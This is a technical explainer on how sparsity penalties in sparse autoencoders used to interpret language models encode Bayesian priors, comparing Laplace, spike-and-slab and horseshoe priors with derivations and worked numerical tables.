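# What prior beliefs about neural representations do sparsity penalties encode?

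## How does a sparsity penalty become a prior belief?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to analyze the internal workings of a larger one. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction represents something a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. The sparsity penalty is a term in the training loss that keeps the sum short by penalizing some sums more than others.

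Statisticians often read penalties of this kind as priors, meaning probability distributions over the possible answers, held before anyone has looked at the data. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs lose to baselines as simple as logistic regression or prompting when a researcher wants to detect or steer a concept chosen in advance, but do better at finding concepts that nobody had specified. The prior matters in practice because there are no known correct answers to check those unspecified concepts against, so a person reading the output has little chance of noticing if the penalty favours some kinds of concept over others.

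### Superposition and the linear model

Single neurons are a poor unit for taking a network apart. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation for such mixtures is superposition, in which the model represents more features than its layer has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the model itself is thought to represent. Each feature has its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

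A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others, and reading one feature picks up interference from those it overlaps with. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, point out that this overlap is useful only if features are rarely active. When many are active at once, the interference cancels the benefit of representing more features. The superposition hypothesis therefore predicts that the model's features are sparse, which also makes the results easier to interpret.

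As an equation, the hypothesis is

x = Dz + noise

where x is the activation, D is the dictionary (a matrix with one column per direction) and z is the code, a list of numbers giving how much of each direction to use. D has more columns than x has entries, and most of z is zero.

When a dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, many codes can produce the same activation. Take the two-dimensional activation (1, 1) and a dictionary of three directions, each of length one: the horizontal axis, the vertical axis and the diagonal between them. One code puts 1 on the horizontal and 1 on the vertical. Another puts √2, about 1.41, on the diagonal and nothing elsewhere. Both reproduce the activation exactly, so choosing between them requires another criterion. *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, an early paper on such dictionaries, uses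 the prior probability of the coefficients. A penalty equal to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values is 2 for the first code and about 1.41 for the second, so minimizing it selects the diagonal. That choice is based on the penalty, not on evidence about whether the model really stores one diagonal feature or two features that happened to be active together.

### What the autoencoder computes

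An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximate activation. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, the encoder computes

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + b′)

where W is a matrix of learned weights, b and b′ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE that may or may not match a feature of the model. The decoder returns Dz + b. With the offset b left out for brevity, training adjusts all of these parameters to lower

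‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

averaged over a great many activations. The squared term measures reconstruction error, R(z) is the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The early language-model SAEs used the L1 norm for R, which is the sum of absolute values from the example above; later designs use other penalties, with other priors. Bricken and colleagues fitted their SAEs to 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of anything from 512 to 131,072 directions.

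The columns of D must have a fixed length, usually one. Otherwise, training could halve an L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling every column of D and halving every code. Fixing the lengths also gives the entries of z a common unit, which is necessary for any belief about how large they should be.

An SAE's codes follow the prior encoded by its penalty only approximately, because the encoder produces each code in a single pass, whereas classical sparse coding searches for the best code for each activation. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) use the term "amortization gap" for the amount by which the loss of the encoder's code exceeds the lowest loss any code could reach. Bricken and colleagues accepted a weaker solver partly because it is fast on large datasets, and partly because they worried that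 a stronger one might recover features that the model itself cannot read from its activations.

### From loss to prior

Suppose that the noise in the linear model is Gaussian, with variance σ² in every dimension. Given a code z, the probability density of seeing the activation x is then

p(x | z) ∝ exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ²)

so that activations close to Dz are likely and distant ones are not. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior to give the posterior, the probability of each code once the activation is known:

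p(z | x) ∝ p(x | z) p(z)

The code with the highest posterior density is the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate. Maximising a product is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, so the MAP estimate is the z that minimises

‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ² − log p(z)

Multiplying the whole expression by 2σ² does not move the minimum:

‖x − Dz‖² − 2σ² log p(z)

This is the SAE loss, up to a constant, provided that −2σ² log p(z) equals λR(z) plus a constant. Solving for the prior gives

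p(z) ∝ exp(−λR(z) / 2σ²)

and minimising the loss over codes, with the dictionary held fixed, is MAP estimation under that prior. Mencattini and colleagues prove the same result and fold σ² into the penalty weight. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, write the prior as exp(−λR(z)), which amounts to setting σ² to one half. The algebra is not in dispute, although Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, note that other Bayesian interpretations are compatible with the same training criterion.

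When R is the L1 norm, the exponent is a sum with one term per latent, and the exponential of a sum is a product. Each latent therefore has a separate prior, a Laplace distribution with scale 2σ²/λ, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that decay exponentially on both sides. ReLU codes cannot be negative, which leaves only the right-hand half of the curve, an exponential distribution with mean 2σ²/λ. In the two-dimensional example, a scale of 1 gives the diagonal code about 1.8 times the prior density of the alternative.

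Suppose the dictionary has one direction, the activation z is a single number, and λ = 1, so that the loss for an observed value x is (x − z)² + |z|. If x is 5, the exact code z = 5 has a loss of 5. Lowering z to 4.5 gives the minimum loss, 4.75, of which 0.25 is error and 4.5 is penalty. If x is 0.4, the exact code has a loss of 0.4, a code of 0.1 has a loss of 0.19, and a code of zero has the minimum loss, 0.16. The general rule, called soft thresholding, moves every value towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero. This pull towards zero is called shrinkage. In Bayesian terms, 4.5 is a compromise between an observation of 5 and a prior concentrated near zero, while an observation as small as 0.4 is easier to attribute to noise.

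The noise variance σ² does not appear in the loss, so λ fixes only the ratio between the prior's scale and σ², not the prior itself. With λ = 1, the noise variance could be 0.5 and the prior mean 1, or 0.05 and 0.1, or 5 and 10. All three pairs turn 5 into 4.5 and 0.4 into 0, but they represent very different beliefs. The probability of a value above 5 is 61 per cent under an exponential prior with mean 10, 0.7 per cent with mean 1, and about 2 in 10²² with mean 0.1. Checking the prior's scale against measured values therefore requires an independent estimate of the noise. The exponential shape is easier to check because it does not depend on σ².

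Older work in the same tradition did specify the noise variance. In *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture*, Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki set it to 2.5 per cent of the variance of their images and listed the parameters of the prior separately. A reader can therefore get the prior directly from the paper, which is not possible with an SAE loss.

### From photographs to language models

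The loss comes from research on vision. Olshausen and Field wanted to explain why some cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to small, oriented structures at a particular scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), they took 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes and trained 192 "basis functions", which correspond to the columns of D, to reproduce the patches as sparsely as possible. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the functions had become localised and oriented, much like the receptive fields physiologists had measured. Three penalties, |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), gave qualitatively similar results.

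Olshausen and Field already note in a figure caption that the cost can be interpreted as the negative logarithm of a prior over the coefficients, assuming the coefficients are statistically independent. The penalty log(1 + x²) then corresponds to a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails than a Laplace distribution. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, a memo by Olshausen, worked out the connection by recasting the algorithm as a form of maximum likelihood. Their longer paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), considered dictionaries with more elements than the input has dimensions, where making the code sparse selects only the elements needed to represent a given input.

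Olshausen and Field were looking for an efficient code, so they wanted its coefficients to be as independent as possible. In interpretability, researchers want to find out whether a language model's features are independent, and a tool that assumes they are is less useful for that.

The early researchers also did not choose their priors because they had measured the coefficients and found a match. Olshausen and colleagues say in a footnote that a mixture of Gaussians would better capture the sharp peak at zero, but that they did not use one because maximising the posterior would then be very hard. A later study of natural images, *On the choice of a sparse prior*, compared several penalties under the usual constraint that each unit's activity have unit variance. The constraint largely dominated the objective. The coefficients had similar distributions under different penalties, and those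 distributions did not match the priors. This may partly explain why the three penalties of 1996 behaved so alike, since Olshausen and Field also held the variance of their coefficients equal. A prior can therefore yield sensible-looking directions and still be wrong about how the coefficients are distributed.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues each applied the method to language models with an L1 penalty. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Automated scoring rated their directions as more interpretable than neurons or principal components, though the advantage shrank in later layers. Bricken and colleagues justified the penalty by appealing to a long-standing hypothesis that many natural variables are sparse, and to the few known features of language models, which looked very sparse. These are reasons to expect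 sparsity in general, but they give no specific reason to choose the exponential distribution that the L1 penalty implies.

### Four beliefs

The prior behind an L1-trained SAE with non-negative codes is a product of terms (1/b) exp(−z/b), one for each latent on each token, where b = 2σ²/λ. This prior encodes four beliefs that researchers can test with measurements on language models.

One belief is that each feature's activation strength follows an exponential distribution, with many weak values and progressively fewer strong ones. Using a single λ with directions of equal length makes the expected distribution the same for every feature.

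In reality, a feature's firing rate, the share of tokens on which it is active, is separate from how strongly it fires, but this prior links the two. An exponential distribution has only one parameter, so changing it to make a feature rarer also makes the feature weaker. The prior therefore cannot represent a feature that is rarely active but strong when it is.

The prior multiplies a separate term for each latent, so it treats latents as independent. Under this prior, a latent for Paris would be no more likely to fire alongside one for France than alongside one for tax law.

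The last belief is that each token's code is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, regardless of what came before it or how far into the passage it is. Lubana and colleagues show that this follows from summing the penalty over tokens. It also means that shuffling the activations from a page of prose and their codes into the same random order doesn't change the loss. Mencattini and colleagues prove this for image patches, and the result carries over directly to tokens.

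## How do Laplace, spike-and-slab and horseshoe priors treat small and large values?

Statisticians usually compare sparse priors on a much simpler problem than training an SAE. A list of n true values, θ₁ to θₙ, consists mostly of zeros, and each value gives one observation

y = θ + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and independent from one observation to the next. The task is to estimate every θ from its y. An SAE would face the same problem if all its dictionary directions were perpendicular, because projecting the activation onto each direction would give one noisy reading per latent. Real dictionary directions overlap, so the readings interfere with one another, and most SAE codes cannot be negative. Results from the simple problem are therefore a guide to how a prior behaves in an SAE, not a guarantee. Fixing the noise variance at 1 also means that each penalty weight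 corresponds to exactly one prior.

### The three priors

The Laplace prior, which the L1 penalty implies, has the density

p(θ) = (1/2b) exp(−|θ|/b)

Under a Laplace prior with scale b and Gaussian noise of unit variance, the MAP estimate soft-thresholds the observation at 1/b. The single parameter b sets both how rare large values are and how large they get.

The spike-and-slab prior has a separate parameter for each:

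θ = 0 with probability 1 − w

θ ~ N(0, ψ²) with probability w

Here w is the inclusion probability, the expected share of non-zero values, and ψ sets their typical size. The slab need not be Gaussian. In *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, Piironen and Vehtari (2017) note that many statisticians regard the spike-and-slab prior as the gold standard for sparse problems, although its results can be sensitive to the choice of w and ψ.

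Carvalho, Polson and Scott (2010), in *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals*, proposed a continuous alternative that has no separate spike:

θᵢ ~ N(0, λᵢ²τ²), with λᵢ ~ half-Cauchy

In the horseshoe prior, all values share a global scale τ, and each has its own local scale λᵢ (unrelated to the penalty weight λ), drawn from a half-Cauchy distribution with density 2/(π(1 + λᵢ²)) for positive λᵢ. Half of the draws are below 1, but about 6 per cent exceed 10 and 0.6 per cent exceed 100. A small τ pulls all the values towards zero, but an occasional very large λᵢ lets a single value stay far from zero.

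The horseshoe density of θ has no closed form, but Carvalho and colleagues proved tight bounds on it. For τ = 1, it lies between (K/2) log(1 + 4/θ²) and K log(1 + 2/θ²), where K is about 0.127. Both bounds go to infinity as θ approaches zero and fall off like 1/θ² for large |θ|, so the density does too. The Laplace density has a finite peak and exponential tails.

### Where the horseshoe gets its name

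If λᵢ and τ were known, the prior and the noise would both be Gaussian, and the posterior mean would be

(1 − κᵢ)yᵢ, where κᵢ = 1/(1 + λᵢ²τ²)

The shrinkage weight κᵢ ranges from 0, which leaves the observation unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with zero. Because λᵢ is unknown in practice, the horseshoe estimate uses the posterior mean of κᵢ.

A prior on λᵢ is also a prior on κᵢ. Take τ = 1 and drop the subscripts, so that λ² = 1/κ − 1. Changing variables multiplies the half-Cauchy density by |dλ/dκ| = 1/(2λκ²). Since 1 + λ² = 1/κ, the density of κ is

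(2κ/π) × 1/(2λκ²) = 1/(πκλ) = 1/(π√(κ(1 − κ)))

This is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. Its graph is high at both ends and low in the middle, like a horseshoe. Under this prior, most values are likely to be either nearly pure noise or nearly pure signal, though a third of the probability lies between 1/4 and 3/4.

The spike-and-slab prior allows only two values of κ, 1 for the spike and 1/(1 + ψ²) for the slab. A Laplace prior is a mixture of Gaussians whose variances follow an exponential distribution. For b = 1, the density of κ is proportional to κ⁻² exp(−1/(2κ)), which falls to zero as κ approaches 0. Bhadra, Datta and colleagues (2017) point out in *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* that this density peaks near κ = 1/4 and decays on both sides, so the Laplace prior is poorly suited both to removing noise and to preserving large signals.

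Lowering τ shifts the horseshoe's probability towards κ = 1. The prior mean of 1 − κ is τ/(1 + τ), which is close to τ when τ is small. At τ = 0.01, about 98 per cent of the probability lies above κ = 0.9 and only 0.6 per cent lies below κ = 0.5. The global scale τ therefore controls sparsity much as w does in the spike-and-slab prior. Piironen and Vehtari use this correspondence to set τ from a guess at the number of non-zero values. They sum 1 − κ over all the values and treat the total as an effective count of non-zeros. Here, a guess that 1 per cent of the values are non-zero gives τ = 1/99.

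### Three observations under three priors

The table gives the estimates under each prior for observations of 1, 3, 6 and 20. The Laplace prior has b = 0.5, which makes the soft threshold 2. The spike-and-slab has w = 0.01 and a slab of N(0, 25), and the horseshoe has τ = 0.01. Only the first column contains MAP estimates.

| Observation y | Laplace, MAP | Laplace, posterior mean | Spike-and-slab, posterior mean | Horseshoe, posterior mean |
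|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.00 | 5.77 | 5.63 |
| 20 | 18 | 18.00 | 19.23 | 19.90 |

The spike-and-slab figures come from a formula in Bhadra, Datta and colleagues (2015), *The Horseshoe+ Estimator of Ultra-Sparse Signals*. The posterior mean is

ω × ψ²/(1 + ψ²) × y

where ω is the posterior inclusion probability, the probability that θ is not zero now that y is known. At y = 3, the observation is about 15 times as likely under the slab as under the spike, but the prior odds were 99 to 1 against the slab, so ω reaches only 13 per cent. At y = 1 it is 0.3 per cent. At y = 6 the slab is more than six million times as likely, ω is practically 100 per cent, and the only shrinkage left is the factor 25/26.

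The horseshoe figures come from a numerical integral for the posterior mean given in *The Horseshoe Estimator* (van der Pas, Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2014). The estimate keeps less than 1 per cent of the observation at y = 1, 7 per cent at y = 3 and 94 per cent at y = 6. It reaches half of the observation at about y = 4, a slightly larger value than the spike-and-slab's changeover, where ω passes one half at about y = 3.6.

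The soft threshold returns 1 for an observation that is probably noise under the other two priors, and it subtracts 2 from a large observation that they leave almost unchanged. Using the posterior mean instead of the mode doesn't fix the shrinkage of large values, so the difference comes from the priors rather than the choice of summary. With b = 0.5, the Laplace prior gives a true value beyond ±5 a probability of about 1 in 22,000, compared with about 1 in 300 for the spike-and-slab and about 1 in 1,000 for the horseshoe.

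### Why the tails decide what happens to large values

For unit Gaussian noise, the posterior mean satisfies

E(θ | y) = y + (d/dy) log m(y)

where m(y) is the density of observations that the prior predicts. The amount of shrinkage is therefore the downward slope of log m, and for large y under these priors that slope depends on how fast the tail falls.

The Laplace prior's exponential tail has a constant logarithmic slope of −1/b, so the prior subtracts 2 whether the observation is 6, 20 or 2,000. The horseshoe's 1/θ² tail has a slope of about −2/y, so its shrinkage is about 0.1 at y = 20 and keeps falling as y grows. Under the Gaussian slab, observations have variance 26 and the slope is −y/26, so shrinkage grows with y and, in this example, exceeds the Laplace prior's above y = 52. A spike-and-slab prior therefore preserves large values only if its slab is wide enough or has heavy tails.

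Carvalho and colleagues extended this formula to the horseshoe, whose infinite density at zero violates the usual conditions, and proved that for any fixed τ, the amount of shrinkage is bounded across all observations and tends to zero as y grows. They also explained that suppressing noise more strongly with a Laplace prior requires a smaller b, which increases the amount subtracted from large signals. With the horseshoe, τ can be reduced to suppress noise while the local scales preserve large signals.

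Their simulations suggest that this matters a good deal. In one set, 5 per cent of the true values were non-zero, with sizes drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. The total squared error was about 250 with no shrinkage, 171 with a Laplace prior, and 32 with either the horseshoe or a spike-and-slab method. The Laplace method estimated its prior's scale from the data, so a poor guess by the experimenters did not cause its larger error. The horseshoe's advantage depends on there being many values near zero and a few large ones. When half the values were non-zero and their distribution had light tails, its error rose to 244, compared with 251 for no shrinkage and 235 for the Laplace prior.

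Another simulation by Carvalho and colleagues mixed ten signals, ranging in size from 0.5 to 5, with varying numbers of noise observations. For the case with 1,000 noise observations, the table compares the spike-and-slab model's posterior inclusion probabilities with the horseshoe's average value of 1 − κ.

| Signal size | Spike-and-slab inclusion probability | Horseshoe 1 − κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
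| 3 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 88% |

The agreement is surprising because the horseshoe has no separate component for zeros, and 1 − κ is not the probability that a value is non-zero. Carvalho and colleagues nevertheless suggest calling a value a signal when 1 − κ exceeds one half. Weights computed from a Laplace prior do not agree with the inclusion probabilities in this way.

Both methods also adapted to the amount of noise. For the signal of size 3, the horseshoe weight was 62 per cent among 100 noise observations and 3 per cent among 10,000. An observation of 3 is weaker evidence of a signal in the longer list, because chance alone produces many like it. Because all the values share τ, the method can estimate from the data how strongly to shrink them. A fixed penalty weight does not adapt in this way, although a researcher can adjust it by hand.

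### What the theorems guarantee

The usual benchmark for a sparse estimator is the minimax risk, the lowest expected total squared error that any method can guarantee whatever the true values are. If k of the n values are non-zero, and k is a small share of n, this risk is about 2k log(n/k). With 100 non-zero values among 10,000, the risk is roughly 920, compared with 10,000 for using the observations themselves as estimates.

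Van der Pas and colleagues proved that the horseshoe comes close to this benchmark. Their result assumes independent Gaussian noise of known variance and applies in the limit where n and k grow while k/n goes to zero. If τ equals k/n, the worst-case risk of the horseshoe's posterior mean is at most about twice the minimax risk. Setting τ to a higher power of k/n gives the same rate but a larger constant in the bound. The full posterior distribution also concentrates around the true values at the minimax rate.

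τ still affects the uncertainty in the posterior. If τ is much larger than k/n, the posterior can be too spread out. If it is much smaller, the posterior for signals of moderate size can be far too narrow around wrong estimates. Van der Pas and colleagues recommend setting τ to (k/n)√log(n/k), which is about 0.021 in the example with 100 non-zero values.

Errors are largest for signals of intermediate size. As τ becomes small, the horseshoe shrinks no observation by more than about √(2 log(1/τ)), which is 3.0 for τ = 0.01. It shrinks most values well below that level close to zero and leaves most values well above it nearly unchanged. Near that level, signal and noise are hard to tell apart under any prior, because the observations themselves are ambiguous. In simulations with 400 values, van der Pas and colleagues found that the error peaked for signals of about 3.5.

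All this assumes that k is known. One simple way to estimate τ is to count the observations above √(2 log n), about 3.5 for n = 400, and divide by n. With a lower limit of 1/n, this estimate has a slightly weaker guarantee, but it can miss signals close to the cut-off. Carvalho and colleagues instead gave τ a half-Cauchy prior. In the simulation by van der Pas and colleagues where half the values equalled 10, this prior produced estimates of τ between 3.1 and 7.3, although the true share was 0.5. They suggest restricting τ to between 0 and 1. According to the 2017 survey by Bhadra and colleagues, later proofs extended the near-minimax guarantee to versions that learn τ from the data, under suitable conditions.

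Learning τ can also fail in the opposite direction. *Bayesian Global-Local Regularization* (Datta, Polson and Sokolov, 2025) works out a simple case in which all values share one scale, with no local scales. The estimated τ is exactly zero whenever the sum of the squared observations is no larger than noise alone would produce on average. Two signals of size 4 among 1,000 values add 32 to a sum whose random variation has a standard deviation of about 46, so the estimate would collapse to zero about one time in four and erase both signals. The horseshoe's local scales complicate the analysis but don't entirely remove the danger. When the noise level is unknown, Datta and colleagues also advise defining the prior on τ relative to the noise's standard deviation, because a prior on an absolute scale can lead to collapse even when there is a large signal.

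Other priors share the horseshoe's near-minimax guarantee. *Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem* (Van der Pas, Salomond and Schmidt-Hieber, 2015) gives general conditions sufficient for it. They require tails at least as heavy as a Laplace distribution's but not too heavy, and a lot of probability near zero relative to the tails, more so as the true values become sparser. Several priors meet these conditions without an infinite peak at zero. The Laplace prior has too little probability near zero, so its full posterior converges too slowly, even though its MAP estimate comes close to the minimax rate. The convergence rates therefore give little reason to abandon the L1 penalty for someone who only wants a point estimate. The constant bias on large values and the gap in the simulations are stronger reasons.

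### Exact zeros and small values

The theorems above concern strong sparsity, where most values are exactly zero. Weak sparsity allows every value to be non-zero. One common definition sorts the values by size and requires the jth largest to be at most a constant times j^(−1/q), where q is positive. With q = 1 and a constant of 10, the values could be 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, with the thousandth at 0.01. A small fraction of the values accounts for most of the total, but a count of the non-zeros would include all of them.

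The spike-and-slab prior with a spike exactly at zero expresses strong sparsity. The horseshoe gives an exact zero a probability of zero but favors many tiny values, so it is closer to weak sparsity. Bhadra and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the horseshoe+ prior, argue that weak sparsity is more realistic in some applications. In gene-expression studies, for example, most genes have a negligible effect on the outcome, but few have exactly zero effect.

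In a language model, a feature may be completely absent from most tokens, or it may be weakly sparse, meaning that it is usually present at a very low level. An L0 count treats latents at 0.001 and 10 as equally active, so it is informative in the first case but can be misleading in the second. We can't tell which case holds from an SAE's zeros, because a soft threshold also produces exact zeros from weakly sparse values.

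A prior can also estimate well when its assumptions are false. The horseshoe's near-minimax theorem applies to lists with exact zeros, which have probability zero under the horseshoe prior. Conversely, van der Pas, Kleijn and van der Vaart cite proofs that suitable spike-and-slab methods estimate some weakly sparse lists at the minimax rate. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence about whether the small values are exactly zero.

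### Two modified priors

The horseshoe's refusal to shrink large values becomes a problem when the data say little about them. Piironen and Vehtari give the example of logistic regression in which some predictor separates the two outcomes perfectly. The data then favour an ever larger coefficient, and with tails as heavy as the horseshoe's the posterior mean may not be finite. Their regularised horseshoe replaces each local scale with λ̃ᵢ, defined by

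λ̃ᵢ² = c²λᵢ²/(c² + τ²λᵢ²)

The regularized horseshoe replaces λᵢ² with c²λᵢ²/(c² + τ²λᵢ²), which is almost λᵢ² when τλᵢ is much smaller than c. When τλᵢ is much larger than c, the prior on θᵢ is approximately N(0, c²). So c acts as the width of a slab, and the original horseshoe corresponds to a spike-and-slab prior with an infinitely wide slab. With c = 5, the shrinkage factor κ is at least 1/26, so an observation of 20 gives an estimate of at most 19.23, compared with 19.90 under the original horseshoe. Piironen and Vehtari recommend putting a prior on c unless there is good information about how large the values can be.

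The spike-and-slab lasso makes the spike in the spike-and-slab prior continuous. It mixes two Laplace densities, a narrow one that replaces the point mass at zero and a wide one that serves as the slab. For example, the narrow density might have a scale of 0.25 and 99 per cent of the weight, and the wide one a scale of 5. Near zero, almost all the density comes from the narrow component, so the prior pulls estimates towards zero with a force of nearly 4. Further out, most of the density comes from the wide component, and the force falls to 0.2. The MAP estimates for observations of 1, 3 and 6 are then 0, 0 and 5.8.

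A single Laplace density shrinks small and large values with the same force. The mixture removes most of the resulting bias on large values while keeping the sharp corner at zero that gives exact zeros in the MAP estimate. But its penalty is no longer convex, so it can have several local minima, and an optimiser may stop at one that isn't the global minimum.

### The computational price

In the simple problem, where each observation depends on only one value and w is fixed, the spike-and-slab prior's inclusion probability has a direct formula. Computation becomes much harder when dictionary directions overlap, because whether one latent should be on then depends on which others are on, and n latents have 2ⁿ on-off patterns. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained would have 2¹³¹⁰⁷² patterns for every token. Bhadra, Datta and colleagues (2019) note in *Horseshoe Regularization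 for Machine Learning in Complex and Deep Models* that polynomial-time algorithms exist for the posterior mean in the simpler setting, and that fast methods can search for the mode of a continuous version such as the spike-and-slab lasso. Exploring the full posterior still takes an extremely large amount of computation.

The horseshoe has no on-off switches, so a sampler can update many of its parameters together. But Piironen and Vehtari report that its heavy tails can give the posterior an extreme funnel shape, with a narrow neck that standard samplers have difficulty entering. Van der Pas, Kleijn and van der Vaart also warn that computation slows as τ gets smaller, and very sparse problems require a small τ.

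The horseshoe's posterior mean also contains no exact zeros, and its posterior mode is awkward to use. The prior density is infinite at zero, so for a fixed τ the posterior density is infinite there too, and the mode is zero even for an observation of 600. Tew, Schmidt and Makalic (2022), in *Sparse Horseshoe Estimation via Expectation-Maximisation*, avoid this by first finding the most probable scales with the coefficients averaged out, then finding the most probable coefficients given those scales. The resulting estimate is sparse, but it is defined somewhat differently from the MAP estimate that an ordinary penalty gives.

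Approximation can make the Bayesian calculations much faster, but with an unpredictable loss of accuracy. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) compares several methods for regression with spike-and-slab and horseshoe priors. One of them, variational inference, fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. In the paper's simulations, it ran 7 to 30 times faster than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, but its squared error was 3 to 90 per cent higher. On some real data sets it was 100 to 400 times faster and predicted about as well or better, but in other cases the error grew more than a hundredfold.

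The Laplace prior's MAP estimate takes far less computation. In the simple problem, it needs one subtraction and one comparison per value, and for non-negative values a ReLU with an offset of −2 computes it exactly.

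## Which prior does each sparse autoencoder penalty encode?

The rule p(z) ∝ exp(−λR(z)/2σ²) turns any penalty R(z) into a candidate prior. The prior is proper if its integral over all codes is finite, so that it can be scaled to integrate to one. Most penalties in current use give improper priors. An improper prior can still yield a MAP estimate, but we cannot draw sample codes from it to compare with real ones, and it gives no definite probability that an active latent will be strong.

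### Penalties that grow with magnitude

The exponential prior behind the L1 penalty is proper, but it assigns zero probability to a code being exactly zero. The zeros in an L1-trained SAE's codes come from soft thresholding instead.

A worked example shows how tightly this prior ties rarity to weakness. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 perpendicular directions of unit length, and the true values really do follow an exponential distribution with mean b, in units of the noise's standard deviation σ. The MAP estimate is non-zero whenever an observation exceeds 1/b, which happens with probability

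Q(1/b) + ½ exp(−1/(2b²))

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. For 50 latents to be active on an average token, about 0.3 per cent of the dictionary, b has to be about 0.31. The largest of the 16,384 true values on a token then has a median of only 3.1σ, slightly below the estimator's threshold of 3.3σ. An L1 prior with the right count therefore leaves even the strongest latent on a typical token barely distinguishable from noise.

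Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe a variant that Anthropic researchers had introduced earlier that year, in which each latent's value is multiplied by the length of its dictionary direction:

R(z) = Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The product zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. Doubling a direction and halving its code leaves this penalty unchanged, so the directions no longer need a fixed length. The penalty puts an exponential prior with mean 2σ²/λ on the length of each contribution, the same prior that ordinary L1 puts on the codes of unit-length directions.

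The Lp penalty replaces z with z^p, where p lies between 0 and 1. Its prior, proportional to exp(−λz^p/2σ²), is proper for every positive p. The prior's tails are heavier than exponential but fall faster than any power of z. With p = ½, the pull towards zero is λ/(4√z), so a value of 100 shrinks by one-twentieth as much as it would under L1. The pull grows without limit as z approaches zero. Observations below about 0.94λ^(2/3) give an estimate of exactly zero, and at that threshold the estimate jumps to two-thirds of the observation. As p approaches 0, every non-zero value incurs the same penalty, so the total penalty becomes proportional to the number of non-zero values.

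The penalty log(1 + z²), one of the three that Olshausen and Field tried in 1996, gives the prior

p(z) ∝ (1 + z²)^(−λ/2σ²)

This is a Student-t distribution with λ/σ² − 1 degrees of freedom, and it is proper only if λ is greater than σ². The Cauchy distribution is the case λ = 2σ². Large values shrink by only about λ/z, but raising λ to make the codes smaller also makes the tails lighter, so a single parameter again controls two separate beliefs. Because the penalty is flat at zero, it shrinks a small observation y to about y/(1 + λ), never to exactly zero. Any exact zeros in an SAE with this penalty would come from the ReLU.

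### The tanh penalty

Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues, at Anthropic, described a penalty in February 2024 that levels off completely. The function tanh(cz) starts at 0, rises with slope c, and flattens out at 1. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, published a training recipe that uses it in the form

R(z) = Σ tanh(c zᵢ‖dᵢ‖), with c = 4

A contribution of length 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.96, and one of length 1 receives a penalty of 0.999. The recipe scales activations so that their average length is the square root of their dimension, which is 64 for a 4,096-dimensional layer. Nearly every contribution large enough to matter therefore receives about the same penalty.

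Near zero, the implied prior looks like an exponential distribution with mean 2σ²/(cλ). Further out, it levels off at exp(−λ/2σ²) times its height at zero. The area under this curve is infinite, so the prior is improper. Conerly and colleagues also add a penalty on latents that do not fire, because large dictionaries tend to accumulate dead latents, which never fire. As a prior, this term slightly favours non-zero codes, but its weight is several million times smaller than the main penalty's.

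### L0 and the spike-and-slab prior

The L0 penalty charges λ for every non-zero latent, whatever its value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues combined it with an activation function called JumpReLU, which gives each latent a threshold t:

JumpReLU(u) = u if u > t, and 0 otherwise

Here u is the pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before applying the activation function. Unlike soft thresholding, JumpReLU leaves values above the threshold unchanged.

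The L0 penalty makes sense as a limit of the spike-and-slab prior from the previous section. Taken literally, exp(−λR(z)/2σ²) poorly describes the belief behind this penalty. For one latent, it is constant except for a higher value at zero, and a single point has no area, so an exact zero would have no probability.

To see the connection, write each latent's value as a switch times a size, zᵢ = sᵢaᵢ. The switch sᵢ is 1 with probability w and 0 otherwise, and the size aᵢ follows the slab N(0, ψ²) whether or not the switch is on. If m of the n switches are on, the joint prior is proportional to

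w^m (1 − w)^(n−m) exp(−Σaᵢ²/2ψ²)

Taking −2σ² times the logarithm and adding the squared error gives, up to a constant,

‖x − Dz‖² + (σ²/ψ²)Σaᵢ² + 2σ² log((1 − w)/w) m

If the slab is much wider than the noise, the middle term is negligible. What remains is squared error plus an L0 penalty, with

λ = 2σ² log((1 − w)/w)

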